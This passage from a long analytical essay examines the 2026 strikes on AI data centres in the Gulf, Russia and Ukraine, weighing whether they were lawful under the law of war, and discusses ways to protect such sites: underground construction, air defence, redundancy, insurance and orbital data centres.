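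AI makes computing more valuable to armies. *Bombing Clouds* (Buzatu, 2026) says AI-assisted systems reportedly helped American forces find and rank about 1,000 targets in Iran in 24 hours. An army that chooses targets this way depends on its servers much as it depends on fuel, so it would be odd if an enemy could lawfully bomb its fuel depots but never its servers.

Alcala and Nasu argue that a data centre can be a target before an army has used it. They think a contract for military use can be enough to show what the enemy intends, and that very powerful computers might qualify because an army could turn to them for extra capacity. They also warn against presuming that data centres are targets. Klonowska and Schmitt disagree that a contract can be enough, and require that the particular site serve the military now or be certain to do so later.

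The two positions are compatible if the contract names a building, but a general agreement with Amazon, which has sites all over the world, doesn't name one. Spare capacity is also a weak reason to attack, because almost any large AI data centre could be useful to an army. Very few would be protected unless the attacker also needed evidence that the army planned to use that particular one.

OBrien (2026), in *Targeting Data Centers As An Effective Tool Of War*, predicts that countries will regard data centres as effective and legitimate targets from now on. This forecast may prove right, but effectiveness does not make a target lawful, just as a city's hospitals would not become lawful targets because bombing them might put pressure on a government.

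### The case for presuming civilian use

Most data centres have no known military customers. Article 52 requires an attacker who is in doubt about a normally civilian object to presume that it is not in military use. The US Defense Department's manual on the law of war has a similar presumption. An attacker therefore needs evidence that the building itself is in military use, not just a general suspicion about its owner.

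The Lebanese digital rights group SMEX wants data centres never to count as lawful targets. But it also urges governments and companies to take precautions to keep them from becoming lawful targets. That advice implies that military use could make a data centre a lawful target, which is closer to existing law.

Moffet and Travers make a stronger argument. They doubt that a bomb can hit only the military servers in a shared building, so they think an attack on the building may be indiscriminate, meaning that the attacker cannot confine it to a military target. This is hard to sustain as a general rule under the prevailing view of dual-use objects, which holds that a military objective is a lawful target even if civilians use part of it.

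Klonowska and Schmitt are more persuasive on proportionality. A commercial site may run software for transport, hospitals, electricity or desalination, which supplies much of the drinking water in Gulf cities. When the possible harm is that serious, the attacker should also need better evidence. They say that how sure the attacker must be depends on the value of the target, the chance of success and the harm to civilians if the attacker is wrong, but they don't give a percentage.

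### Industries that sustain a war

The United States takes a wider view than most countries of what contributes to military action. Its manual includes industries that support or sustain the enemy's ability to fight, and gives power stations and oil refineries as examples. Critics answer that almost every business helps to pay for a war through its taxes, so this view would leave little protection for civilian property.

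Biggerstaff defends a narrower version. He agrees that contributing to an enemy's economy is not enough, but thinks an attacker can sometimes trace money from a particular site to military operations. In that case, he argues, the site is not immune just because its contribution is financial. His main example is oil. Ukraine's security service says oil funds around 90% of Russia's defence budget, and two Baltic ports reportedly handled nearly half of the country's oil exports. A former Pentagon general counsel has said that each extra link between an object and the fighting makes the military advantage of attacking it less certain.

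Yandex is a much weaker case than an oil port. Some of what its taxi app earns goes to the state in tax, and some of that tax goes to the army. Even the American view would probably not allow an attack on a data centre for that reason. It might allow an attack on one that processed payments for imported weapons. The missile strike on Bank Sepah's data centre in Tehran might be easier to defend on this ground, if the attacker could show that the bank's computers handled such payments.

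### Whether data are objects

Article 52 protects civilian "objects", and lawyers disagree about whether data are objects. The *Tallinn Manual 2.0*, an influential 2017 study of how international law applies to cyber operations, reports that most of its experts thought data are not objects, because people cannot see or touch them. On this view, a hacker who erases a country's birth records has not attacked a civilian object unless the loss causes physical harm or stops a system from working.

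That result looks strange now that records exist mainly on computers, because an army could lawfully delete an archive but not burn the same records on paper. Treating every file as an object also causes problems. Armies routinely interfere with enemy propaganda websites, and altering one of those pages might then count as an attack on civilian property. CCDCOE's *Scenario 12* considers propaganda separately from military data and essential civilian data. Protecting only essential civilian data would avoid both problems, but states would have to agree on a list of what is essential.

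Such agreement is unlikely soon. *The Applicability of International Humanitarian Law to Cyber Operations* compares Russian and Western approaches and finds that their differences over digital sovereignty and how to attribute cyberattacks hinder common rules. It recommends that states clarify the status of data as a protected object.

Whether data are objects matters less for a drone strike than for hacking, because a drone strike damages tangible things. It can still affect proportionality. A $300 disk might hold the only copy of a town's land register. If data are objects, the attacker must consider the loss of the register as well as the disk; otherwise, the direct damage is only the broken disk. Under the narrow definition, which excludes data, much of what Amazon's and Yandex's customers permanently lost in 2026 might count only as the price of the hardware.

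UNIDIR raises the possibility that military data could itself be a lawful target, and that a country could attack a building to destroy the data stored there. This would probably add few new targets, because a building can already become a military objective if it stores important military data.

### Iran's, Russia's and Ukraine's justifications

Just Security quotes Iranian state television as saying the strikes on Amazon were meant "to identify the role of these centres" in supporting the enemy. Taken literally, this would make the attack unlawful, since a commander has to identify a target's role before attacking it. The Intercept's version has "highlight" instead of "identify". The purpose would then be publicity, which is not a military advantage either.

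Iran's other explanations are better legal justifications. According to Hickey and colleagues, Iran claimed that the American military used the sites for intelligence analysis and war simulations. Nhamo reports that the Revolutionary Guard said it chose the Bahrain site because Amazon hosted American military work there, and that Amazon declined to comment. If Iran had good evidence for these claims, the sites could have been military objectives. Klonowska and Schmitt think the American military would be more likely to use Gulf data centres to run AI than to store data, because running AI nearby reduces delays.

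However, Iran has published no such evidence, and the United States restricts where its military data can go. Vincent Boulanin, of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, told Euronews (2026) that the sites were very likely purely civilian and the attack therefore unlawful. Moffet and Travers call the strikes likely war crimes, while Klonowska and Schmitt say there is too little public information for a firm judgement. On what is known, the strikes look unlawful, because Iran should have presumed that the sites were civilian if it only suspected military use. Secret Iranian intelligence could change that conclusion, but only if Iran had it before 1 March.

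If Ukrainian data centres processed military intelligence, as Russia claims, they would meet the first condition. Russia's claim about fast internet for soldiers is weaker. Military communications can be a lawful target, but Russia would need to show that each building carried them and that losing it would make a real difference to the troops. Russia would also have to justify the danger to people in central Kyiv, where one of the attacks killed at least three.

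Russia's "Digital detox" caption weakens its legal case because it presents the loss of civilian internet access as the point of the strikes. So does the Institute for the Study of War's view that Russia mainly wanted to hurt Ukraine's economy. If Russia expected no other gain, the strikes were unlawful.

Ukraine described its October strikes as retaliation, according to Digital Economic Security Lab's *Data centre warfare* (2026). This is a poor legal argument because Article 52 prohibits reprisals against civilian objects. Russia's attacks on Ukrainian data centres therefore do not entitle Ukraine to attack Russian ones. But Zelenskyy was making a political statement, and an attack on a military objective does not become unlawful because the attacker calls it retaliation.

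Ukraine could make a better case for attacking some sites than others. The machine-tool plant around the Sasovo data centre might have been a lawful target if it supplied arms makers. Yandex's supercomputers could have done military work, but Ukraine would need evidence that they did or soon would. Sberbank's unfinished site in Balakovo could qualify only because of its intended future use, so Ukraine would need evidence of a plan to use it for military purposes.

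Ukraine would also have to justify attacking each building. Khachatryan criticises its attacks on more than twenty Wildberries warehouses for this reason. Zelenskyy had called the campaign "long-range sanctions". A government can sanction a whole company, but the law of war requires an attacker to assess each building separately. Hitting three Yandex sites in four days raises the same concern, because military work at one site would not make the other two lawful targets.

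The Digital Economic Security Lab reports that the outages affected glucose monitors, which people with diabetes rely on to judge how much insulin they need. Injury to patients would count in the legal assessment if Ukraine could foresee it. Ukraine may not have been able to do so on 8 October, but it had more reason to expect such harm by the later strikes, when the effects of the first ones were becoming public.

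### Host states that are not fighting

The UAE and Bahrain were not at war with Iran until it attacked them. Klonowska and Schmitt conclude that the attack started an armed conflict between Iran and each state, so the rules on targets protected civilian objects there from the start of the attack. The UN Charter separately governs whether Iran could use force on their territory at all. It generally prohibits force except in self-defence or with the Security Council's authorisation.

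Cloud computing could bring many more countries into this position. UNIDIR points out that an army's data centres can be abroad, and that an enemy might feel compelled to strike neutral states to reach them. The Israeli intelligence files in the Netherlands are an example. Even if the files had made the Dutch building useful enough to Israel to count as a military objective, that alone would not have given Israel's enemies a right to bomb the Netherlands.

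Neutral states must not let a country at war use their territory as a base, and some governments hold that the country's enemy may act if a neutral state cannot or will not stop serious violations. But under a 1907 Hague Convention, neutral states do not have to prevent countries at war from using telephone and telegraph cables, including privately owned ones. A cloud company that only passes on messages resembles a telephone company, but running an army's targeting software goes much further, and the 1907 rule is a weak guide to what the host government must do in that case.

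### Proving what a server was doing

León Castellanos-Jankiewicz, a lawyer at the Asser Institute in The Hague, told The Intercept that even cloud providers often cannot tell what their data centres support. Google executives had privately worried that they could not see how Israel's military was using their services. A provider may run different customers' work on the same machines, separated by software, and can move that work to another building within minutes. Good evidence that a building does military work might therefore be out of date within days.

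Nhamo writes that an attacker "never has to prove which workload justified the strike". That is often true in practice, because the evidence may come from spies or intercepted messages that a government will not reveal, and a fire can destroy the servers. Legally, the attacker must still have had the evidence before it fired. An owner who wanted to prove that a building did no military work would have to account for every customer's software, much of which the owner cannot read.

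Courts can sometimes avoid this problem. In 2024 the International Criminal Court issued arrest warrants for four senior Russian officials and commanders over strikes on Ukraine's power grid. Its judges reasoned that even if some of the power plants were military objectives, the expected civilian harm was clearly excessive. A court could take the same approach to a data centre by assuming that the army used it and examining the expected harm to civilians. This would be harder for most data centres than for power plants, because the physical harm from losing heat and light in winter is more obvious than the harm from losing a payment app.

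The ICRC is developing a "digital emblem", a secure electronic version of the red cross that would mark the computer systems of hospitals and aid organisations. An attacker could use it to recognise that a hospital depends on a server, but Hickey and colleagues caution that it may not solve the problem of shared buildings. They also suggest that companies label military work and publicise which of their sites are civilian. That could protect the civilian sites, but if a company publicised all of them, its customers' enemies could work out by elimination where the military work was.

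## October 2026: proposals to protect data centres on the ground

On 17 October 2026, nine days after Ukraine's first strike on Yandex, Euronews published an interview with Mehdi Paryavi. He argued that the strikes should make Europe rethink where it builds data centres for AI. According to Kitson, his argument starts from AI's role in combat, such as making drones more precise. Armies need computing power for this, so destroying a data centre may weaken a country's forces as well as its banks.

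Paryavi thinks building in remote places is no longer enough. New sites may have to go underground, into reinforced bunkers or behind missile defences such as Israel's Iron Dome, and he concedes that this could slow the growth of AI. He wants Europe to build more slowly and to put its data centres in a few heavily secured zones shared between countries. He says this would also help with shortages of workers and energy.

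### Paryavi and the International Data Center Authority

The title "UN adviser" probably does not refer to a UN post. International Telecoms Week's speaker biography, *Mehdi Paryavi*, lists the UN among the organisations he advises but mentions no position there. His International Data Center Authority (IDCA) has links to the UN, but they do not mean that he speaks for it. The IDCA joined the Global Compact, a voluntary UN scheme for businesses, in August 2025. In May 2026 it agreed to work with a UN-backed network of universities, according to the SDG Transformation Center's *IDCA and the SDSN Sign MoU in Rome* (2026).

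IDCA calls itself a think tank, but the UN Global Compact's *Company Information* lists it as a privately held American company. It writes standards for data centres and certifies owners who meet them. In July 2025, IDCA (2025) announced that it would audit Khazna Data Centers, which is building the infrastructure for the UAE's huge AI campus. In April 2026, IDCA (2026) released a new version of its standards, updated for AI.

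IDCA could therefore gain if Europe adopted uniform, heavily secured designs, because owners might pay it to certify them. Paryavi's advice to build more slowly works against that interest. When he announced the Khazna deal, he presented growth as an opportunity, predicting that the world's data centre capacity would rise from about 55 gigawatts to as much as 300 by 2030. His commercial interest is not a strong reason to dismiss his argument, but several of his proposals concern air defence, and his expertise is in running data centres.

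### Underground sites and stronger buildings

A few metres of rock or packed earth can absorb the blast of a small drone's warhead. Some heavier weapons can reach deeper, but they cost far more.

Underground servers still need electricity, fibre and cooling from the surface. If water carries the heat out of a 100-megawatt site and warms by 10 °C on the way, the flow must be

100,000 kW / (4.2 kJ per kg per °C × 10 °C) ≈ 2,400 kg per second

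At that rate the water would fill an Olympic swimming pool in about 17 minutes. It must then be cooled, usually in coolers above ground, and the backup generators need air and exhausts. An attack on this equipment could still stop the servers, but the chips and the data would probably survive. Burying a data centre therefore does more to protect data than to prevent outages. If Amazon's Dubai servers had been underground, customers might still have faced a long outage, but they would have been much less likely to lose their files.

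The UAE has gone furthest in planning for this. Officials reviewing its 5-gigawatt campus are considering putting some of the data centres underground, according to the Reuters report carried by The Straits Times, *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks* (2026). They may put those with the most sensitive data, such as the armed forces', inside mountains. That would also separate military from civilian computing, as the law of war encourages. But most of the UAE is flat desert, and its mountains, in the north and north-east, are closer to Iran than Abu Dhabi is.

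Reuters could not establish how much the changes would cost or how long they would take. Operators in the United States, China and Europe have avoided some of the digging by moving into disused mines, caves and Cold War bunkers, but few of these could hold a gigawatt of AI chips. A new underground site will almost certainly open later than one on the surface. If its owner has already bought chips that stay competitive for five years, a year's delay wastes a fifth of their useful life.

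The UAE is also likely to use blast-resistant concrete. It may not stop a direct hit by a large missile, but it can limit the damage from a near miss, like the one at Amazon's Bahrain site. Owners can add concrete around equipment at existing sites, as Ukraine has done with some of its electricity transformers.

### Air defence

Iron Dome uses radar to track an incoming weapon, calculates where it will land, and fires a missile to intercept it if that place is worth protecting. One battery can cover up to about 150 square kilometres, so the UAE's original 26-square-kilometre campus would have fitted inside that area.

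Commonly quoted prices are about $100 million for an air-defence battery and $50,000 for each interceptor. That is little compared with a $25 billion facility, but the owner may not be able to buy a battery, because manufacturers can make only a limited number and armies want them for cities and bases. During a war, a government might also have to choose between guarding a data centre and guarding the power station that supplies it.

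Three of Reuters' sources said the UAE's new design includes interceptors and electronic jammers. Jamming can cut a drone off from its operator or from satellite navigation, and each use costs very little. But a drone that steers by its own sensors may keep flying, and jamming can also disrupt nearby aircraft and phones. Many data centres set their clocks by satellite signals, so they would need another source of accurate time during jamming.

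Even good defences let some weapons through, as Iran's attacks on the UAE and Bahrain showed. An air defence battery is also a military objective. Placing one beside a data centre does not make the data centre a lawful target, but it gives the enemy a lawful target next door. The first phase of the UAE campus is already near a military target, Al Dhafra Air Base, according to two people who spoke to Reuters. The base hosts American troops, and Iran has attacked it. Its defences might protect the campus, but a missile aimed at the base could miss and hit the servers.

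### A cheap drone and a $25 billion facility

Most public estimates put the price of a Shahed drone between $20,000 and $50,000. Even at the higher price, Paryavi's $25 billion facility costs as much as 500,000 drones. Countries still defend refineries and airports, which also cost vastly more than a drone, so the ratio alone does not show that defending a data centre is hopeless.

One drone will not destroy the whole facility. Suppose an enemy launches 100 drones, the defenders stop 90, and each of the remaining ten ruins 1% of the $25 billion site. The drones cost $5 million and do $2.5 billion of damage, but each one the defenders stop saves them $250 million. On these figures, firing a $4 million Patriot missile at a $50,000 drone would be worthwhile, and the defenders' main worry is running out of missiles.

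The price ratio also leaves out the chance of an attack. Let p be the yearly chance of a serious one, L the share of the facility that protection would save, V the facility's value and T the number of years it stays in use. Protection is then worth up to

p × L × V × T

If L is 20%, V is $25 billion and T is five years, a 10% yearly chance of attack justifies spending $2.5 billion. A 0.1% chance justifies $25 million, a quarter of the price of an Iron Dome battery. These odds are invented, but they show why an owner might reasonably build a bunker in Abu Dhabi and only a good fence in Portugal. The formula covers only the owner's loss, whereas a government would also consider the harm to patients and bank customers, so it might want more protection than the owner would pay for.

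### Spare capacity and copies elsewhere

The UAE's likely changes also include extra backup power and cooling. A site that needs four chillers might install five, so that it can keep running if it loses any one of them. The fifth chiller adds a modest cost, but it can burn in the same fire as the others if it stands beside them.

Spare computing costs more. An operator that has n equal sites and wants to keep everything running after losing k of them has to buy

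n / (n − k)

times the computing it needs. With three sites, surviving the loss of one takes 1.5 times as much, but surviving the loss of two, as happened in the UAE, takes three times as much. With ten sites, surviving the loss of two takes only 1.25 times as much. Yandex lost three of its five or six sites, so it would have needed between 2 and 2.5 times its normal capacity to keep everything running. Having many small sites therefore makes spare capacity cheaper, although each one needs its own guards, grid connection and fibre.

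Copying data is much cheaper. At about two cents per gigabyte per month, a typical list price, a second copy of the 10 petabytes that Ukraine moved abroad would cost around $200,000 a month. A bank that copies its data every hour can still lose up to an hour's payments, and it needs computers elsewhere to run its software. Most of Amazon's Gulf customers recovered this way.

Backup copies should be stored somewhere the enemy is unlikely to attack. Estonia keeps copies of important state databases in Luxembourg, under a 2017 agreement that gives the servers legal protection similar to an embassy's. The government has to trust the host country and rely on the cables between the two countries.

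### Splitting AI training between sites

Backup copies can save a finished AI model, but they do not replace the chips needed to train the next one. An owner could limit the loss of chips by training a single model across several sites at once.

This is hard because the chips normally have to combine their results after every step of training, and a step might take ten seconds. For a model of a trillion numbers, at two bytes each, the results come to two terabytes. A one-terabit-per-second link would take 16 seconds to send them, so the chips would spend more time waiting than calculating.

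Newer methods let each site train alone for hundreds of steps before the sites combine their results. With 500 steps of ten seconds each, the 16-second exchange happens only once every 83 minutes or so and barely slows training. The model may turn out slightly worse for the same amount of computing, the owner has to pay for more buildings and links, and chips lost in an attack are still as hard to replace as before. But if an attack destroys one of four equal sites, training can continue at three-quarters of the speed.

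A company worried about Iranian drones might welcome splitting, while supporters of Mutual Assured AI Malfunction might see it as a danger because it makes sabotage harder.

### Guarded zones or scattered sites

In response to the year's attacks, Paryavi wants Europe to gather its data centres in a few guarded zones, but four of Reuters' sources said the UAE would probably replace its single large campus with a network of sites across the country. IDCA certifies Khazna, the company building the campus.

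The main argument for zones is that data centres can share costs. Five data centres in one place can share an air defence battery, a guard force and a strong grid connection, while five that are 100 km apart each need their own. A zone also needs fewer skilled technicians, who are scarce, than separate sites would.

The case for scattering is that it limits how much an attacker can destroy at once. If a country with 100 interceptors has one zone, all 100 protect it. If it divides the computing equally between ten distant sites, each gets ten interceptors. An enemy can overwhelm any one site more easily, but doing so destroys only a tenth of the computing. Concentration makes a serious loss less likely but larger if it happens. A single hit on the substation could cut all power to a zone with one grid connection.

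The Council on Foreign Relations published its analysis the day before Paryavi's interview. It agrees with him that the sites are hard to defend and replace, and that governments and companies can reduce the risk, but it puts more emphasis on where companies build. It argues that cloud companies cannot reasonably promise customers in the Gulf that the disruption will not happen again, and that the region will remain risky long after the war with Iran. It also considers size a weakness, so its reasoning suggests building smaller sites farther from likely enemies.

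The evidence from 2026 supports scattering if some sites are out of the enemy's reach. Scattering limited Ukraine's losses, but it did not protect Amazon in the UAE or Yandex, because drones could still reach their separate sites. There is little evidence about Paryavi's guarded zones, because no data centre hit that year is known to have had heavy defences of its own.

Scattering data centres seems better for cloud services, because software can move to another site and copies are easy to make. Paryavi's argument for a single zone is stronger for AI training, which still works best with many chips close together. Even for training, a country that builds one zone is relying on its defences to hold.

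### Europe's AI gigafactories

The European Commission wants to triple the capacity of Europe's data centres within five to seven years, which means growth of about 17% to 25% a year. It also hopes to raise €200 billion for AI infrastructure, including €20 billion for gigafactories, according to the Greek newspaper To Vima.

The gigafactory fund is therefore smaller than the $25 billion that Paryavi says one facility can cost. His figure is closer to the price of the UAE campus's first phase, which is $30 billion for one gigawatt, or $30 million per megawatt. The Commission originally planned gigafactories with about 100,000 advanced chips each. If each chip draws a kilowatt, a site would need 100 megawatts before cooling and would cost about $3 billion at the UAE's rate. Losing it would still be a large loss, but a $3 billion site justifies much less spending on protection than a $25 billion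 one.

The Commission has issued tenders for several gigafactories, but Kitson reports that it has not said whether geopolitical risks will affect the plans. If the Commission wants underground halls or separate power supplies, it would do better to ask for them before construction starts. Adding them later is much harder, which is the best reason for Europe to slow down.

Slowing down also has drawbacks. The Commission wants Europe to depend less on the United States and China, but if Europe builds fewer data centres, its companies will have to rent more computing abroad. Some of that computing could be in the Gulf, where the risk of an attack is higher.

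The threat in most of Europe is also different. A missile strike on a gigafactory in a NATO country could start a war with the whole alliance, whereas sabotage is easier to deny. If the attempted arson in Vilnius is typical, guards and fire protection should take priority over missile defences like Iron Dome at most European sites. Countries close to Russia have more reason to worry about drones.

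CFG, a Brussels think tank, has a narrower proposal than Paryavi's. It wants the EU to create "special compute zones", some with high-security designs. Certain critical uses of AI would be possible only inside designated public data centres, and larger member states would have to support the high-security versions. CFG recommends a single EU regulation because the alternatives it considered would either need 27 countries to pass their own laws or risk going too far. Limiting the most expensive protection to the most critical work seems more practical than giving every gigafactory a bunker.

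### Russia's protection plans

On 12 October, Russia's digital minister, Maksut Shadaev, told a parliamentary committee that Yandex had suffered an unprecedented attack. He said the digital and defence ministries were working out how to provide cover for its sites, according to Rossiyskaya Gazeta's *Минцифры и Минобороны ищут решения для защиты российских дата-центров* (2026).

Yandex's services were still running, which Shadaev took as a sign that the company had paid enough attention to spare capacity and to spreading out its equipment (Kuznetsov 2026, *Шадаев*, on the state news site Vesti). His assessment was too generous, given how long the disruption lasted and how much data Yandex lost.

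By 26 October Russia's digital ministry had approved guidance on protecting data centres from drones and other air attacks. It proposes putting strategically important ones underground or in bunkers, according to Meduza's *Russia's Digital Development Ministry proposes placing strategically important data centers underground* (2026), which cites a document seen by the newspaper Kommersant. Meduza calls the measures recommendations, whereas Radio Svoboda's *В России разработали требования к защите дата-центров от атак дронов* calls them requirements. If they are only recommendations, owners can decline to pay for them.

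Bunkers would do little for the data centres Russia already has, because companies cannot simply move them underground. Nor would they change Russia's rule on storing data within the country. If the government allowed it, a company that mainly wants to keep its records safe could store a copy in a country Ukraine is not attacking, which would be far cheaper and quicker than building a bunker.

### Who pays for protection

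Companies usually pay for stronger walls, spare chillers and copies of their own data. The state normally provides air defence, because few countries let a private company operate missiles. In the UAE, company and state are hard to separate. The AI company G42 leads the campus project, and G42's controlling owner, Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed al Nahyan, is the country's national security adviser and the president's brother. G42 told Reuters that work was going ahead as planned and that it kept the details under continuous review.

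Daniel Benaim, a former American diplomat, told Reuters that Gulf states need stronger infrastructure partly to reassure investors, because the war has damaged their reputation for safety. They may therefore spend more on protection than the expected damage to the buildings alone would justify.

Ordinary property insurance generally excludes war, so an owner has to buy separate cover. The Council on Foreign Relations cites a Semafor report from 1 April that the price of war insurance in the Gulf had risen by 1,900%, to twenty times its earlier level. The cost to a data centre's owner depends on the earlier price. If the owner of a $25 billion facility had paid 0.05% of its value each year, the annual premium would have risen from $12.5 million to $250 million. If the insurer then offered to halve the premium for a better-protected site, the owner would save $625 million over five years and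 could spend that on concrete and backup systems.

Insurance can pay for a new building, but it does not recover lost data or get replacement chips delivered sooner. Customers therefore bear part of the loss even when the owner is fully insured, and they have to pay for their own backups.

On 30 November Iran's security chief, Mohsen Rezaei, again threatened American-linked data centres in the Middle East. He told CNN that attacks on them could cause the "greatest economic crisis of the century" and would affect the wealth of every family in America (Cook, 2026, *Iran threatens US-owned data centers*). The direct damage would be far smaller. American households own well over $150 trillion, so losing the whole $30 billion first phase of the UAE campus would cost them less than 0.02% of their wealth, even if they owned all of it. Losses from falling share prices could be much larger if investors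 decided that other AI data centres were also at risk.

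## Plans to put AI data centres in orbit, and whether they would be safer there

Several companies want to put servers in orbit. They began planning this mainly to get more electricity, but the attacks of 2026 gave them another argument, that servers might be safer there. According to a commentary from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, the Gulf strikes have helped to make orbital data centres look attractive.

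By December 2026 only small experiments had flown, such as Starcloud-1 and a Google test satellite with four AI chips. Ordinary satellites also run some AI software, for tasks such as spotting clouds in images and planning the satellite's own work (*AI Infrastructure in Space*, 2026).

### Google's Project Suncatcher

Google announced Project Suncatcher in November 2025. *Towards a future space-based, highly scalable AI infrastructure system design* (Agüera y Arcas, Beals and colleagues, 2025) describes an example with 81 satellites in a sun-synchronous orbit at an average height of 650 km. All the satellites stay within 1 km of the centre of the group, and neighbours are about 100 to 200 metres apart.

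The satellites fly so close together because their chips have to exchange results constantly. Google wants laser links that carry about 10 terabits per second, at least 100 times the capacity of those satellite makers sell today. A laser beam spreads as it travels, so at long range, doubling the distance cuts the light a receiver collects to a quarter. After 5,000 km the beam is at least 190 metres wide, and a 10-centimetre telescope catches very little of it. Google has sent 800 gigabits per second in each direction over a short distance in the laboratory.

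Holding the formation should not take much fuel. The satellites follow slightly different orbits that all take the same time to complete, so the group changes shape twice on every trip round the Earth but stays together. The bulge at the Earth's equator distorts the pattern a little, but small adjustments can correct this.

Google launched its first Project Suncatcher prototype on 1 October 2026, on a SpaceX rocket from California. The satellite is the size of a fridge (Ruwitch and Brumfiel, 2026, *Google launches Project Suncatcher, a step towards AI data centers in space*). It will show how Google's AI chips, called TPUs, cope with the launch, radiation and extreme temperatures (Rojas, 2026, *Google tests AI chips in orbit with Project Suncatcher satellite*). It cannot test flying in formation because it is a single satellite.

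The next satellites are due to fly on a New Glenn rocket in early 2029, and each should have about as much computing power as one rack on the ground (EconoTimes' *Google Selects Blue Origin for 2029 Orbital AI Satellite Launch* (2026)). If a rack draws 100 kilowatts, a group of 81 satellites would draw about 8 megawatts, a third of what the chips in a large European AI factory need.

### SpaceX's Starmind

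SpaceX has a much larger plan. On 30 January 2026 it asked the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses American satellites, to approve up to one million data-centre satellites at heights between 500 and 2,000 km. According to the FCC's *Space Bureau Accepts for Filing SpaceX’s Application for Orbital Data Centers* (2026), some would fly in sun-synchronous orbits and others in orbits tilted at 30 degrees to the equator. Lasers would link the satellites to each other and to Starlink, which would carry their traffic to the ground.

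The FCC approved part of the plan on 25 November, for heights between 500 and 1,002 km. SpaceX now calls the system Starmind. The satellites would measure 70 to 75 metres, about the length of a large airliner (Szondy, 2026, *FCC greenlights SpaceX's million-strong orbital data center constellation*).

SpaceX may use two of its six proposed height bands, both below 600 km, under the debris plan it has already submitted. Before using the other four, which start at 686 km, it must submit a final plan for disposing of dead satellites. GeekRadar's *SpaceX can put data centers in orbit* (2026) explains that the FCC normally requires satellites at these heights to re-enter the atmosphere within five years of finishing their work. SpaceX wants to move some of the higher ones into other orbits instead, including orbits around the Sun.

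SpaceX had also asked to be exempt from the usual deadlines, but the FCC set some anyway. One satellite must be working by November 2033, 100,000 by 2035, 500,000 by 2038 and the full million by 2040. To reach a million by then, SpaceX would have to launch an average of almost 200 satellites a day from now on, not counting replacements. About 13,000 satellites are in low orbit today.

At 100 kilowatts each, a million satellites would draw 100 gigawatts, nearly twice the 55 gigawatts that Mehdi Paryavi gave for all the world's data centres in 2025. SpaceX has not shown that it can build this. Elon Musk has said that space will be the cheapest place for AI within two or three years. But the company has warned investors that the technology is unproven and may never be commercially viable, according to a Reuters report cited in Via Satellite's *Space Is Coming for Silicon* (2026). Companies tend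 to list every possible risk in such warnings, so this one does not mean that SpaceX expects to fail. Still, the million is best read as a legal maximum. EconoTimes' *FCC Conditionally Approves SpaceX Plan* (2026) points out that the approval does not show that any Starmind satellite is operating.

### Blue Origin and China's Three-Body constellation

Blue Origin, Jeff Bezos's rocket company, joined the competition in March 2026 with its own plans for orbital data centres. Its New Glenn rocket is due to launch Google's satellites, so the company could profit from orbital computing even if its own system never flies. According to GAO, the FCC had received three applications from American companies for large constellations of orbital data centres by April. The FCC was still reviewing other companies' proposals when it approved Starmind.

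China has more computing satellites in orbit. It launched the first twelve satellites of its Three-Body Computing Constellation in May 2025. In August 2026 the Beijing University of Posts and Telecommunications said it had put the world's first orbital computing cloud into regular operation. Customers can send it a task, watch it run and get the results back. The Lowy Institute's *The cloud is moving into orbit* reports that more than 100 users had made hundreds of requests. That is only a few requests per user, so the service is closer to a trial than a commercial cloud, but neither Google nor SpaceX had anything similar in operation.

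### Sunlight, land and the price of a launch

A solar panel in the right orbit can collect up to eight times as much energy in a year as one at a middling latitude on the ground, according to Agüera y Arcas and colleagues. An orbital data centre also needs no land, cooling water or connection to the electricity grid. SpaceX got its partial approval in ten months, while some European developers face a ten-year wait for a grid connection.

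The main obstacle is the cost of launch. Forethought estimates that solar power in orbit would cost the same as off-grid power on Earth if launches cost about $250 per kilogram, and would be cheaper than any current source on Earth at about $50. Launches now cost around $1,500 per kilogram, about six times the higher of these figures.

Google's researchers looked at how quickly that might happen. SpaceX's prices have fallen by about 20% each time the total mass it has launched has doubled. If the company starts at $1,800 per kilogram, the price after n more doublings is

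$1,800 × 0.8ⁿ

The price would reach $200 after nearly ten doublings. SpaceX had launched about 400 tonnes at the starting point, so it would need to launch some 370,000 tonnes more. That would take about 1,800 flights of Starship, its largest rocket, or 180 a year for ten years. The researchers conclude that the price could reach $200 by about 2035, but warn that the result depends heavily on the starting point.

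At a launch price of $200 per kilogram, launching a satellite like one of today's Starlinks would cost about $810 a year for each kilowatt of power it produces, if the cost is spread over five years. American data centres pay between $570 and $3,000 a year per kilowatt for electricity. This comparison makes orbit look somewhat cheaper than it would be, because the $810 does not include building the satellite.

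Forethought is more optimistic about the date. In May 2026 it thought orbital data centres could compete on cost within three to five years if Starship's development stayed on schedule, but it did not expect them to hold a meaningful share of the world's computing before 2030. Karen Howard of GAO expected large orbital data centres in the mid-2030s. In its own briefing, GAO said only that companies plan to deploy some data centre satellites by then.

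The mid-2030s seem more realistic for orbital data centres that could replace a large site on the ground. Companies would need cheap launches, and would also have to mass-produce a kind of satellite that nobody has yet flown at full size. The FCC's first deadline is for one working satellite by 2033, which doesn't suggest much confidence in an earlier date.

### Heat, radiation and repairs

Experts disagree about how serious the cooling problem is. Tokos (2026), in *Orbital data centers’ feasibility gap is a governance risk*, shares GAO's doubts about large data centres, but Forethought thinks radiators are manageable and might cost less than cooling on Earth.

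The basic physics supports Forethought. A satellite that uses 100 kilowatts needs about 105 square metres of two-sided radiator at 30 °C. At the panel efficiency Google's researchers assume, it also needs about 370 square metres of solar panels, so the radiator is smaller than the panels. But GAO is right that nobody has shown such cooling working at scale. The satellite still has to carry heat from a few very hot chips to the edges of a large radiator for years, with no technician to make repairs.

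Radiation wears chips out and can change a stored 1 into a 0. Google tested its TPUs with a beam of protons. The memory was the part most sensitive to accumulated damage, and it began to malfunction after nearly three times the dose Google expects in five years. Random errors would affect roughly one answer in three million. That rate is probably acceptable for running a trained model, but Google has not established how such errors would affect training, where one wrong number can carry over into later steps.

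Repairs are a harder problem. A technician can replace a chip that fails on the ground, but when one fails in orbit, its share of the solar panels and radiators goes to waste. Forethought estimates that an operator might need about 38% more of this hardware over five years because failed chips cannot be replaced. GAO says companies may retire data centre satellites sooner than other kinds, which could leave more debris.

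### The case that orbit is safer

The Shahed drones that hit Amazon's buildings cannot reach a satellite hundreds of kilometres up, because their propellers need air. An arsonist like the one in Vilnius could not reach it either. An orbital data centre also has no neighbours who might breathe smoke from a fire, and no substation outside its fence that could be attacked. Forethought adds that data may be harder to steal from an orbital data centre, presumably because a thief cannot walk in and remove a disk.

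Computing in orbit could also avoid the undersea cables that Iran has threatened to cut. If a Dubai bank rented computing from Starmind instead of a data centre in Europe, its traffic could travel by radio and laser through Starlink.

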